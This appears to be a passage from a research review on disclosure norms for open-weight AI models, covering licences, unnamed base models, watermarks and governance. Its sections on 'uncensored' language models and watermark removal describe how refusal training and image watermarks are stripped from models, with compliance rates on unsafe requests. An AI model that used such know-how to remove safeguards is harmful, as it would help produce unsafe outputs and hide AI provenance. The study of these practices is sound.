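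Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action. Uploaders could also produce the same pattern by simply choosing the licence they know best. This second explanation fits another of their findings, that fine-tunes of the same parent have metadata more similar to each other's than to the parent's. If uploaders were careless independently, their metadata would differ from the parent's in different ways, so the similarity suggests that many use the same training programs and fill in the same fields by habit.

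### Licences in applications

*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study by a group at Queen's University in Canada, followed licences one stage further, into software on the code-sharing site GitHub. It found that in 35.5% of 362,424 links between a model and an application, the application replaced the model's licence with an incompatible one. Only 0.4% of applications kept the category of licence designed specifically for AI models, which often forbids certain uses. The 35.5% figure depends heavily on the definition of compatibility. Under the rules in the European Commission's licensing tool, which doesn't cover many AI licences, it would be 3.2%.

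*Don't Trust the Label*, a later study by the same group (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), traced 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset to a model to an application. In 62.3% of them, at least one of the three had no declared licence. Where all three had one, permissive licences were kept from dataset to application in 95.1% of cases, while every category with stronger obligations was kept in fewer than 7%. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has a licence that restricts how it can be used. Of the 321 applications that used StarCoder and stated a licence, 314 did not keep that type of licence.

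The sequence can also make a model look safer to use than its sources justify. all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small and very popular text-analysis model, has an Apache licence and appears in 1,656 of the applications. Of its 21 declared training datasets, nine have no licence and three require derivatives to keep the same terms. A programmer who checks only the model's licence label would not see this. A tenth of the unlicensed datasets account for 89.5% of the cases in which an unlicensed dataset leads to a licensed model, so clear terms for a few dozen or a few hundred old datasets could repair many chains.

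Both studies compare licence labels, so they may overstate how often restrictions are lost. An application's licence normally covers the programmer's own code. If a programmer publishes that code under the MIT licence and includes the model's restrictions in a separate file, a comparison of labels might still record the restrictions as lost. The high survival rate of permissive licences is also weak evidence that programmers check the model's licence. In the 2025 study, about 91% of licences in the applications were permissive, so most permissive labels would have survived even if programmers had never checked.

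*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked whether models labelled as permissively licensed included the actual licence text and copyright notice. Permissive licences require little, mainly that anyone who redistributes the work keep both. Of the 4,077 models checked, 95.8% lacked the full licence text, and only 3.2% had both the text and a notice. Among applications that used models with both, only 5.75% kept the notice.

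Those figures seem to reflect different customs on Hugging Face and GitHub more than burdensome terms, since adding a licence file takes a minute. Of the GitHub applications in the same chains, 74.2% had both a licence text and a copyright notice for their own code. Programmers on GitHub are used to including a licence file, whereas Hugging Face uploaders enter the licence as a tag, and most seem to assume this is enough.

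The loss of notices in applications is partly excusable because many programs download the model from Hugging Face when someone runs them, so the user's copy still comes from a page with the original label. The researchers found these applications by searching their code for the model's full name, so the parent's name survived in every case in this sample, while almost all the notices disappeared. Programs need that name to load the model, and people kept the information their software needed, as they did with saved generation settings.

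### When nobody names the base model

A model's lineage can be traced only if each maker has named the parent model. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face and 95 who use such models in software. Only 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the users had traced a model's lineage beyond its immediate parent. When asked what made tracing difficult, 40% of publishers and 45% of users chose undocumented base models, and 54% of publishers chose information scattered across several sites.

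In the survey, 64% of publishers said that time pressure often or always kept them from completing their documentation, compared with 10% who blamed confidential details about the base model. These answers are consistent with uploaders mostly omitting things because they are in a hurry. But people may be reluctant to admit to secrecy, and only about 7% of the invited publishers took part.

Publishers were also more likely than users to rate disclosure of the base model as critical when choosing a model (49%, compared with a quarter of users). This may help the practice survive among people who modify models, because they suffer when a base model goes unnamed and they also decide whether to name it. The greeting-card company's customers have no influence over that decision.

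A parent model's name can also be too vague to be useful. *Visible but Not Yet Curatable* (Lu, Qian and Jin, 2026) examined 2,214 research papers about small or derivative language models. Only 18.1% had both usable evidence of the parent and evidence of released files such as code or weights. Experts who checked 200 cases could confirm a single parent in 56 and identify at least the model's family in 158. The study used these checks to test its categories, so the proportions may not hold for all papers, but they illustrate a common difficulty. A reader who sees only "based on Llama" can't tell which version's licence applies.

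In the best-known recent case of an unnamed base model, Cursor, which makes a programming tool, launched a commercial coding model called Composer 2 in March 2026 without saying that it was built from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), the connection came out after Kimi employees investigated the model. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) credits users who spotted references to Kimi and pressed Cursor for an explanation.

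Cursor then confirmed it. Lee Robinson, an employee, said that only about a quarter of the computing used for the final model went into the base, and the rest went into Cursor's own training. Cursor had a commercial licence through Fireworks, a company that runs models for others, so it did not obviously break a licence. People criticized Cursor because they expected it to name the model anyway, which is good evidence that some kind of norm exists.

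The criticism seems to have had an effect. Cursor later described how it trained Composer 2 in a paper that names Kimi as the starting point, which outsiders had already discovered. It trained the next version the same way, but *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, still lists that version's additional training data as undisclosed, and outsiders couldn't easily find out what it was.

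Naming the base model also had a political downside. Two US House committees spent months investigating American companies' use of Chinese models. Cursor, which SpaceX bought in August 2026, told them it planned to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk (Faisal, 2026, *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*). There is no public evidence that politics explains Cursor's silence in March. But another company in its position now has a clearer reason to hide a Chinese base model, and more warning that people may find out.

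Cursor was also unusually likely to get caught, because its users are programmers, its product is famous, and the laboratory whose model it used had an interest in claiming credit. Hardly anyone would examine the model behind a greeting-card app. A successfully hidden base model never makes the news, so we can't tell from cases like this one how many companies don't name the base model they used.

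## Watermarks and safety filters in modified versions

People who modify a model can fail to disclose where it came from, as Cursor did. They can also lose or remove the original developer's watermark, or the safety filter that blocks or refuses some requests. These are three separate acts, and evidence about one can mislead about the others.

Suppose Kestrel, the laboratory's image model in the greeting-card example, also came with a filter against sexual pictures. A hobbyist who re-releases Kestrel without the watermark deprives everyone who later sees its pictures of a disclosure. One who removes the filter changes what the model will draw, but hides nothing if the new version is called Kestrel Uncensored. The number of unfiltered models could therefore rise steeply while disclosure about them stayed very good. Another hobbyist might copy Kestrel's model card onto a version whose filter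 no longer works, so that users rely on a protection they don't have.

### Marks in 50 image generators

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 widely used image generators. Ten came from companies running their own models. Another 30 were apps and websites built on other companies' models, which the researchers took from the top results in Google and Apple's App Store. The last ten were on Hugging Face. Five of these were widgets, which let visitors try a model on its page, and five were Spaces, which are apps that members host on the site.

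The researchers asked each system for at least two pictures. One prompt was "A PhD student". The other asked for a deepfake photograph of Donald Trump in a McDonald's, or of a flood in Maastricht if the system refused. They read each system's documentation and any public code, inspected the metadata in the files, and ran the files through the detectors they could find. These were Google's watermark detector, an open-source watermarking library that Stability AI and Black Forest Labs use, and the checking tool for C2PA, an industry standard for signed provenance data.

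| Type of system | Tested | Marking found | Marking found in only some pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company running its own model | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| App or site that names another company's model | 15 | 3 | 3 |
| App or site that doesn't name its model | 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Hugging Face widget | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Hugging Face Space | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Nineteen systems (38%) had some machine-readable marking. Twelve used metadata and eight used an invisible watermark, with Google's Gemini using both. Visible labels were rarer. Four systems always added one, which is the 8% in the paper's abstract. Five more let users avoid the label by choosing an option or paying for a plan, and including them gives the 18% in its results. No system labelled only deepfakes.

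Companies with their own models may have done best because they benefit from marking AI pictures. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that many of these companies also run social networks or search engines, and may not want unmarked AI pictures in their feeds or future training data. Small app developers have no such reason, and their customers may prefer pictures without any sign of AI.

The table also covers a different disclosure: half of the 30 apps and websites built on other companies' models didn't name the model. The greeting-card company's choice not to mention Inkwell would be ordinary among them.

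The 38% figure was probably a little low when it was measured, because the researchers could not detect secret watermarks. Meta, for example, says it uses one but doesn't share a detector. The share may have risen since the test, because the EU's duty to mark AI output began to apply in August 2026, but nobody seems to have repeated the count. *AI Watermarking* (2026) calls marking "limited but growing" and names Google, Meta and Amazon as the only companies its authors knew to have deployed invisible watermarks by September 2025. That list omits Stability AI, whose watermark Rijsbosch and colleagues had already detected, so even specialists can overlook the watermarks that come with open models.

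### Removed on purpose or never switched on

The widget result is weak evidence that people strip watermarks from open models, because four of the five widgets ran an original model (three versions of Stable Diffusion and one of Flux) and only the fifth ran an adapter. Hugging Face supplied the widgets and switched them on by default. Stability AI's own site, DreamStudio, did watermark its pictures. Most likely, the program around the model added the watermark, and Hugging Face ran the weights in a different program.

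Stable Diffusion's history makes this explanation plausible. Its first public release, in August 2022, included a sample program that screened pictures for explicit content and then added an invisible watermark. Both steps were separate from the weights that generate the picture, so anyone who wrote a new program for those weights had to decide whether to include them. Hugging Face's Diffusers library kept the filter as a separate component. For the later model SDXL, Diffusers adds a watermark by default only if the user has installed an optional watermarking package. ComfyUI has neither step built in. A hobbyist who has used only ComfyUI has therefore never removed a watermark or a filter, and may not know that Stable Diffusion came with them.

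Watermarks can also appear without the provider choosing them. In six of the 50 systems, Rijsbosch and colleagues found a watermark that came from the open-source library and that the provider didn't mention anywhere. Five of these six marked only some of their images, which suggests that the providers weren't watermarking deliberately.

Leonardo.Ai is the most telling case because it appears in the study twice. The researchers found no marking in pictures from its own model, Phoenix, but found the watermark in some of the pictures it made with Flux, Black Forest Labs' model. If Leonardo.Ai had decided to watermark, it would presumably have started with its own model. It seems more likely that the watermark came with the Flux software and that Leonardo.Ai left it in place.

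A forgotten watermark can be a clue to a model's origins. Two of the six systems, the mobile apps ChatBox and Wonder, didn't name the model they used, but the watermark suggests it came from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs. This isn't proof, because anyone can add the watermarking library to their own software.

Some people want watermarks removed. Ghosh and colleagues mention watermark removal among the miscellaneous paid requests on Civitai, along with logos and T-shirt designs, though the removal requests may concern ordinary logos on photographs. Researchers could study how often watermarks are left out deliberately by running the same weights in each popular program with default settings. If a program's pictures have no watermark, a missing watermark in an app built on that program isn't evidence of the app maker's intentions.

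The number of derivation steps may therefore matter less for watermarks than for licences. A watermark added by the program that runs the model can disappear before anyone has modified the model, and reappear several steps later if someone runs a derivative in a program that adds one. Like other defaults, this kind of watermark depends on a few software maintainers. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest moving the decision to the model developers, since most of the systems that named another company's model used one from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs. If those two companies built robust watermarks into their models, an app's output would be marked unless the app maker removed the watermark, instead of only when the app maker added one.

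### Marks built into the weights

The survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) recommends marking pictures during generation as more secure than adding a mark afterwards. Tree-Ring, one such method, hides a pattern in the random noise from which the picture starts. The program running the model chooses that noise, so anyone who downloaded the model and ran it with a different program would get pictures without the pattern. Stable Signature, which Meta helped develop, instead trains the mark into the model's decoder, the component that produces the final pixels, so the mark comes with the download.

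Watermarks of this kind can survive major changes to the image. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that Stable Signature remains more than 90% accurate after cropping removes 90% of the image. The watermark can also hold a short code, so a laboratory could use it to record which model made an image.

But tests on cropped pictures don't show whether the mark survives changes to the model, which is what matters for derivative models. The way Stable Signature works suggests different answers for different modifications:

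- An adapter that leaves the decoder alone should preserve the mark, as in the linocut example.
- A quantized copy may have a slightly rounded decoder. The mark may survive this, as it survives small changes to the picture, but that needs testing.
- A merge of two models with the same marked decoder keeps it, since averaging two identical sets of numbers changes nothing. If only one parent has the mark, the result is hard to predict.
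- Further training of the decoder could wear the mark away by accident, because nothing in ordinary training rewards the model for keeping it.
- A distilled model has its own decoder, so it would have the mark only if it happened to learn it from the original's pictures.

Designers could check these guesses by watermarking a model, applying the modifications that hobbyists commonly make, and counting how often the detector still works. That would measure retention in the same sense as it is used for model cards and licences. If the guesses are right, retention would be high for adapters, which are by far the most common derivative models on Civitai.

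However, a mark that survives modification could become less accurate. A picture from Inkwell might still carry Kestrel's code even though Inkwell's maker had blended in someone else's portrait model. The code would correctly show that the picture was AI-made, but people might blame Kestrel's laboratory for a picture that its own version would never have produced. Laboratories therefore have a reason to prefer a mark that identifies a picture as AI-made without naming the model.

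According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, no watermark is secure against a determined person with full access to the model. Everyone has that access to an open model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes watermarks as useful. In practice, their usefulness depends on how many people would bother to remove them, and the six systems with unmentioned watermarks suggest that many app makers leave a default watermark in place.

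### Language models that no longer refuse

In language models, the safety filter is mostly trained behaviour. The developer trains the model to decline certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. Other people then change the weights so that the model stops refusing, and many of them release the modified version under the label "uncensored".

Researchers have counted these models in different ways. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for telltale words in model names, tags and cards. 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, also began with a word search, then used a language model to sort the results into original models, repackaged copies, merges and datasets. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, started from models and datasets already known to be uncensored and used recorded links between parent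 models and their derivatives to classify other models.

| Count | Data up to | Uncensored models found |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies |

The number of uncensored models is growing quickly. 10a Labs found that people released about 89 new originals a month before a tool that automates the process became available in November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. The number of accounts producing them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models of one common uncensored type, compared with about 600 in 2024.

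Models with their refusals removed are still a small part of Hugging Face. The 8,608 that Sokhansanj found were about 0.4% of the more than 2 million models there at the time. They had 43.1 million recorded downloads, only slightly more than the 38.4 million for a single popular model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Even these figures may be too high, because the search terms included "roleplay", and a model can be good at role-play and still refuse harmful requests.

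Lin and colleagues report far more downloads, an average of 15,461 per model and a total of about 179 million. But they define an uncensored model as one without proper safeguards, whether or not anyone removed them. Almost half of the downloads went to ten models. These include Mistral-7B-v0.1 and three versions of GPT-Neo, none of which had been trained to refuse requests. High download counts for such models show that many people use unfiltered models, but not that derivative models are losing their filters.

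According to 10a Labs, taking down an original model does little to reduce the supply because other accounts have repackaged each one an average of 2.4 times, mostly as quantized copies. Three accounts made 52% of the copies. One of them, RichardErkhov, converts models in bulk, and only 6% of its output was uncensored. Some uncensored models are therefore spread by people who copy almost everything and have no particular interest in removing filters.

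### Why makers announce the change

Thousands of people now openly remove safety filters, ignoring any norm that may have existed against it. Yet they appear to follow a disclosure norm unusually well. In 98% of cases, Lin and colleagues could determine from an uncensored model's public description, tags and configuration files how its maker had produced it. 10a Labs could identify the original developer's country for 94% of its entries, which usually requires knowing the base model. By contrast, few models across Hugging Face have any documentation of risks or limitations.

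The labels are also mostly accurate. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. Lin and colleagues ran a similar test on a larger sample and found compliance rates of 69% and 23%. A model called "uncensored" will usually comply with unsafe requests, although it will still refuse some.

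However, these studies can't show what share of makers disclose that they removed a model's refusals, because researchers found most of the models through those disclosures. Suppose people have released 1,000 such models and disclosed the change for 600 of them. A keyword search would find only those 600, so disclosure would look universal when the true share is 60%. Lin and colleagues' method partly avoids this problem, but most of their candidate models also came from searches for words such as "uncensored".

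Lin and colleagues found some makers who didn't mention the change. In describing ToxicHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, its maker didn't say whether the model still refuses requests, but did name the training dataset, which is known to contain harmful material. In tests, the model answered about 93% of harmful requests, which a reader who recognized the dataset could have guessed. Naming a model's parents and data can reveal a change that its maker never stated, which is another reason to value those fields.

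Even makers who announce the change may not be following a norm. Bicchieri's test is whether they would continue if others stopped, and most probably would, because the label attracts users. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, commissioned an uncensored version of a Mistral model and advertised that it refused only 2.2% of requests. Labels also attract people who make copies. Triangle104, which made 11% of the repackaged copies, chose models by looking for such labels in their names and metadata. In the inequality for an uploader's choice, the label has a large private benefit and almost no downside.

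The shared vocabulary looks more like a convention, because people searching for "uncensored" models would not find one labeled with a word its uploader had invented. Some makers may also have political reasons to be open about their changes. The developer of the tool behind the recent growth told NPR that a very small set of companies now decides what is acceptable, and objected to the intellectual climate this creates. Someone who believes that has no reason to hide the change.

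A disclosure that might put visitors off is much less common. Of the models Lin and colleagues counted, 16.5% carried Hugging Face's "Not-For-All-Audiences" flag. They interpret the flag as a moderation decision by Hugging Face, but uploaders can also add it themselves. The contrast suggests that most makers announce the missing filter because it is a selling point, and that few warn people who might not want it.

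### Filters that fail without anyone noticing

Fine-tuning a model for an ordinary task, such as writing code, can unintentionally weaken its refusals, and makers don't advertise damage they caused by accident. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) treats this as a supply-chain risk, because organizations may reuse a fine-tuned model without repeating the original developer's safety training. It measured the damage in small models based on Llama and Qwen, deliberately including some whose model cards had safety notes and some whose cards had none.

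Model cards that don't say whether fine-tuning changed a model's refusals may matter more for ordinary users than openly uncensored models do. Someone who downloads a model with "uncensored" in its name knows what to expect, but a company that picks a fine-tune for customer service may assume that it refuses the same requests as the original. The maker can't warn the company without first testing the model, and copying the original's card would reinforce the company's assumption.

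Chae and colleagues propose a safety card with a notice that the safety properties it describes apply only to that specific release, and that anyone who fine-tunes or redistributes the model must update or replace the card with new evaluations. The notice would at least discourage uploaders from copying old test results. But the requirement has little force on a site that doesn't check, and a hobbyist without the means to test a model might simply delete the card. A shorter statement, such as "I haven't tested whether this version still refuses harmful requests", would be more realistic and would be accurate for many models.

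Honest warnings can also backfire when people rely on automatic searches. Lin and colleagues' program wrongly classified some filtered models as uncensored because their cards warned of unpredictable outputs. One was Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, which had been through safety training. If a platform used a similar program to decide which models to restrict, developers would have a reason to write vaguer cards.

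### Deepfake adapters and what their labels left out

Adapters that reproduce real people are labelled in the same way, but the harm to outsiders is clearer. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 models on Civitai with the searchable tag "Celebrity". Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times by the end of 2024, and most were adapters named after the person they depicted. Some of these people were barely public figures, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

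The name and the tag are accurate disclosures, and people used them to find the adapters. They did nothing for the person depicted, except perhaps help her discover that the adapter existed. She would care most about whether she had agreed to it, and Hawkins and colleagues found no mention of consent in any of the model cards they examined. Hugging Face already required explicit consent from people represented in uploaded content, yet the site hosted almost 200 deepfake models.

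Labels were also less direct for content the rules forbade. Civitai allowed adapters of real people at the time but banned sexual depictions of them. Among the models tagged "Celebrity", 4,998 also had the tag "sexy", while only 77 had "nude" and 46 had "nsfw". Hawkins and colleagues looked more closely at adapters for Flux and identified 130 models that depicted performers in sexual content. None had an explicit name, but many contained hints such as "(18+)". The researchers suggest that makers may obscure a model's sexual purpose to stay within a platform's terms.

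Using labels to enforce a ban can give uploaders a reason to omit them. Before Civitai banned depictions of real people in May 2025, the "Celebrity" tag helped users find adapters for generating them. After the ban, the tag could also help moderators find these adapters, so anyone who uploaded another one had good reason to leave out both the tag and the person's name.

The same could happen to language models. The developer who spoke to NPR is already working to keep the uncensoring tool available in case platforms such as Hugging Face take the modified models down. If the platforms did, some makers would probably move to other sites, and others would stay and drop the word "uncensored". A search for that word would then find far fewer such models, whether or not people had stopped releasing them.

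## What research on open-source communities says about norms without a central authority

When a platform uses labels to enforce a ban, makers have a reason to drop the labels. A community that sets its own rules might avoid this problem, because more of its members would want the rules to work. Open-source programmers ran projects under their own rules for decades before people began sharing model weights, and researchers have studied what kept those projects going.

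### A deepfake project that set its own rules

Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022), in *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, interviewed 11 people who developed, moderated or used an open-source deepfake tool, which swaps one person's face for another's in video. The tool is one of the closest cases to open-weight image models. The researchers chose the project partly because its members were unusually willing to discuss ethics, so other deepfake projects probably do less about ethics.

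The project's public statement says the tool is not for swapping faces without consent or "with the intent of hiding its use". The second condition is a disclosure norm. The leaders had discussed building it into the software as a visible or hidden watermark, along with a filter against pornography. Many participants saw no point, because anyone could edit the code and, as one put it, "just rip it out again". One leader expected everyone to move to a fork without the filter, where they would also escape the project's guidelines and moderators. Others thought it wrong to police what people did on their own computers.

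The leaders also felt bound by their licence, the GNU General Public License (GPL), which lets people use software for any purpose. They had chosen it themselves, although changing it later would have required the consent of many anonymous contributors. The GPL did stop them from forbidding particular uses, but they could still have switched a watermark on by default, since the licence only guarantees that others may remove it. Widder and colleagues argue that participants dismissed technical limits because people could get around them, and overlooked their value in setting a norm. One participant did think restrictions would stop many users who weren't programmers and only wanted a finished video. The image generators that kept a watermark their providers never mentioned suggest that this participant was right.

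Many participants also thought that deepfakes would spread whatever they did, because people could always use a rival tool. That may be true for any one project, but if people on every project reason this way, none of them will act. Similarly, in a threshold model, nobody starts disclosing if everyone is waiting for someone else.

The leaders felt they could control whom they helped. They refused to assist people who wanted to make pornographic deepfakes and banned them from the project's chat server. A fork can copy the code but not the experts who answer questions about it, so this penalty had some effect while the tool was hard to use. But users could easily avoid it by not mentioning their purpose. One leader sometimes saw signs of pornographic use in crash reports and ignored the signs because the reports helped him fix bugs.

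Participants had more selfish reasons to label their videos. Hobbyists wanted credit for how realistic their fakes looked, and professionals wanted clients. These motives encourage disclosure by people who are proud of their work, but not by people who want to deceive.

The project also faced pressure from Google, which had removed it from search results, and GitHub, which had put it behind a login page. One leader said the public statements were a response to this pressure, and GitHub required a code of conduct before it would remove the login page. A central authority was therefore partly responsible for these norms. It was also inconsistent, as the leaders complained that a rival project had apparently escaped such restrictions despite linking to a pornography site.

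### Whether a model can hold a community together

A community can enforce a norm by refusing to help people who break it, but only if those people keep coming back to the same place for help. Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025), in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, examined whether people keep coming back to individual models on Hugging Face. They collected 1,122,334 models from May 2022 to December 2024, along with every comment and proposed change on the models' pages. Only 94,997 models (8.5%) had either. Where there was a discussion, it involved about two people and lasted 43 days on average, counting stray late comments and automated messages.

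Popularity didn't make model communities last longer. Among models with at least ten contributors, activity usually declined over time, and the decline was most consistent for those with more than 100. Popular software projects tend to last, partly because switching to another program takes work, but model users move on to the next release. Choksi and colleagues call them nomadic and give the example of MLX, Apple's software for running models on Apple chips. MLX users' comments surge when a new model appears and then almost stop.

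The researchers also read the discussions around models with the most sustained participation. People mostly asked for help, documentation or access, since outsiders can do little to improve finished weights. Some asked for better disclosure. Within a month of the release of Geneformer, a model for gene data, someone asked its maintainer to update the licence file. Some disclosure was also unprompted and surprisingly frank. The hobbyist who made OrangeMix, an anime model, wrote on its card that many of the models merged into it used a leaked model.

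Choksi and colleagues conclude that such brief engagement makes it hard for norms to develop. Brief engagement almost certainly makes errors in model cards harder to fix too, because readers are likely to correct a card only in its first few weeks, while people may download the model for years. Their conclusion about norms is less certain, because much of the discussion happens on Discord and Reddit, which the study didn't cover, and because users who move from model to model can take their expectations with them. For example, someone who expects this month's MLX models to list their parent models can expect the same of next month's.

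### Ostrom's eight conditions

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, some of them for centuries, without a private owner or a government in charge. The ecologist Garrett Hardin had argued in 1968 that people who share a pasture will ruin it, because each herder gets the whole benefit of an extra animal and bears only a fraction of the damage. Ostrom replied that Hardin had described open access, in which no rules limit use. Many communities have rules, and she identified eight conditions that the long-lasting ones tended to meet.

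*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies the same distinction to AI. It argues that publishing weights only creates open access, and that a model becomes a commons when a community also governs the data, computing power and documentation behind it. Copying doesn't wear out weights the way grazing wears out a pasture, but the labour of documenting and correcting them can run short. The main danger is therefore too few contributors, rather than the overuse Hardin worried about.

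The conditions below follow *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, a summary of Ostrom's 1990 book. Typical open-weight communities meet few of them fully.

1. **Clear boundaries around the resource and its users: absent.** Meta makes people apply for access to its Llama 3 model, but Choksi and colleagues found users directing each other to re-uploaded copies.
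2. **Benefits in proportion to contributions: mostly absent.** Anyone can download a well-documented model without documenting anything in return. Even people who joined a model's discussion left only 1.6 comments or proposed changes on average.
3. **A say in the rules: mostly absent.** Civitai banned depictions of real people because payment companies required it.
4. **Monitoring by users, or by people accountable to them: partly met.** Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible AI in Open Ecosystems*, another version of their Hugging Face study, report that the community closely watched the site's ranking of language models for entries trained on the test questions. There seems to be no comparable effort for model cards.
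5. **Penalties that fit the offence: partly met.** Civitai hides pictures that lack sufficient metadata, which is milder than banning the uploader. On Hugging Face, a blank limitations section carries no penalty.
6. **Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes: partly met.** Every Hugging Face model can have a discussion page, but the result depends on the publisher. Geneformer's maintainer replied to requests for missing data and code, while a thread about rejected requests for Llama 3 drew 53 responses, many of them frustrated.
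7. **Freedom to organize without government interference: mostly met.** *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) gives the example of RWKV, a language model project that has a neutral home in the Linux AI & Data foundation.
8. **Several layers of organization in larger systems: partly met.** Hugging Face offers team accounts within a larger platform, but people whose models share a lineage usually belong to no common body.

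The lack of boundaries may be the hardest problem to fix. A fishing village can keep a rule-breaker off the water, but nobody can take back weights that someone has already downloaded. Boundaries may still be possible around a hosting site, because the platform can refuse to host a rule-breaker's next model.

Some projects do better than the typical case. Garrido-Merchán rates BLOOM, a language model that an open scientific collaboration trained on a public supercomputer, as strong on boundaries, monitoring and giving participants a say in the rules. But that collaboration governed the making of the original model, and someone who fine-tunes BLOOM at home doesn't have to join it or answer to its members.

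### Software projects that break the conditions

Open-source software projects don't meet all eight conditions either, and some have lasted for decades. *Preliminary steps toward a general theory of Internet-based collective-action* (Schweik and English, 2013) classified 174,333 projects hosted on SourceForge in 2009. Developers had abandoned about 69% of them. Another 14% were successful, meaning they had at least three releases and some users, and it was too early to judge the rest.

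They also surveyed 1,403 developers. Most projects, whether successful or abandoned, had a "benevolent dictator", a leader who made the major decisions. This seems to conflict with Ostrom's condition that most people affected by the rules can help change them. The conflict may matter little, since the typical project had one to three developers. The survey had a response rate below 3%, so it may not represent the site well.

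Formal democracy seems to matter less than one might expect in larger projects too. *The Institutions in a Digital Information Commons* (Van Wendel de Joode, 2006) draws on 60 interviews and looks closely at five communities, including Linux and Apache. These communities had voting procedures, but many respondents said they ignored the results and did what they thought best. Shared tools, such as databases and coding guidelines, did more to organize the work because they made other people's contributions easier to find and understand. Disclosure norms on Hugging Face might therefore survive without elections, but they probably depend heavily on the upload form and the programs people use to make models.

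This evidence is limited because Schweik and English measured whether developers kept working together, which a project can do for years with poor documentation. They found that small teams mostly relied on unwritten norms and that successful projects adopted somewhat more formal rules as they grew. Mature projects can have many such rules. *From Collaboration to Regulation* (2026) collected 109 governance documents from three projects, PyTorch, TensorFlow and Paddle, which developers use to build and train models. The software behind a model may therefore have far more explicit rules than the model itself, which makes it a promising place to maintain disclosure defaults.

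### Forking as a way to leave

Contributors who can't vote out a benevolent dictator can still fork the project, taking the code and continuing without the leader. Many contributors to the office program OpenOffice did this in 2010, when they founded LibreOffice. The threat of a fork gives leaders a reason to listen, and may explain why contributors tolerate having so little formal power.

The freedom to fork a project lets users preserve a disclosure norm or abandon it. If the maintainers of an image tool stop saving generation settings, users who rely on those settings can fork the tool and restore the feature. Users can also fork the tool to remove a watermark they dislike. Deleting the watermark step may take only minutes, but someone then has to keep adding the original tool's updates, and other users have to hear about the fork and decide to switch. The deepfake leader who expected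 everyone to leave may have underestimated these obstacles, at least for a watermark that most users would hardly notice.

Most of the obstacles to forking software don't apply to models. A modified model keeps working without updates, so one person can re-release it without its model card and without having to maintain it. Users can try the new version by downloading a file, without moving a whole project.

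Leaving also puts less pressure on a model's publisher. Choksi and colleagues argue that by the time dissenters could organize around an alternative, the community has usually moved on to a newer model. They compare the usual pattern on Hugging Face to a hostile software fork every 50 days. A laboratory that already expects its users to leave within weeks has little reason to fear losing them over a poor model card.

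A platform's copying tools can still help preserve disclosures. GitHub's fork button automatically links each copy back to the original. Chakraborti and colleagues note that Hugging Face had no direct equivalent for models in 2024, so recording the parent model was a separate task. If a button copied the model card and filled in the parent's name, people would be just as free to modify the model, but the disclosures would stay unless someone deliberately removed them.

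### Copyleft as a duty that travels with copies

The best precedent for a disclosure duty that follows every copy is copyleft, which the programmer Richard Stallman devised in the 1980s. Stallman worried that companies would improve his free software and keep the improvements secret. Copyright law normally forbids people to distribute modified copies without permission. Stallman's license, the GPL, gives them permission if they release their versions under the same terms and make the source code available. Version 2 also requires them to mark the files they changed and give the date, which is close to what someone tracing a model's lineage would want to know.

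In *Guarding the Commons*, O'Mahony (2003) used 75 interviews, observation and project records to study how six large software projects protected their work. Five of the projects used the GPL. One informant estimated that the license's conditions affected only 5% to 10% of users, because the others ran the software without changing or redistributing it. A similar duty for models would also affect only a minority of users, mainly those who release derivative models.

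Reports of violations often came from customers who noticed that a commercial product seemed to contain free software, asked the seller for the source code and didn't get it. Only the copyright holders could take legal action, which is one reason some projects encouraged contributors to transfer their copyrights to a foundation. One informant received two to five reports a week, and about one every two weeks was valid.

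GPL enforcers asked violators to comply and to name a senior contact at the company in case it happened again. They usually didn't seek damages. These polite requests had some force because a violator loses the right to distribute the software. Epson Kowa, for example, temporarily withdrew products that broke the licence. Companies also risked criticism on public mailing lists, which one developer called "the court of public opinion". No court had ruled on the GPL when O'Mahony was writing, but a German court enforced it in 2004.

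Overall compliance with copyleft is hard to judge because nobody knows how many violations went unreported. O'Mahony's informants said that most companies made a good-faith effort once someone contacted them. Copyleft terms seem to persist better across Python packages than use restrictions do across models, although that comparison has serious weaknesses.

Open weights lack much of what makes copyleft work, starting with a clear legal basis. It is unclear whether copyright protects weights, since an automatic training process sets the numbers. If it doesn't, a licence may bind only the people who agreed to it, and someone who gets the file from a third party could be free to ignore its terms.

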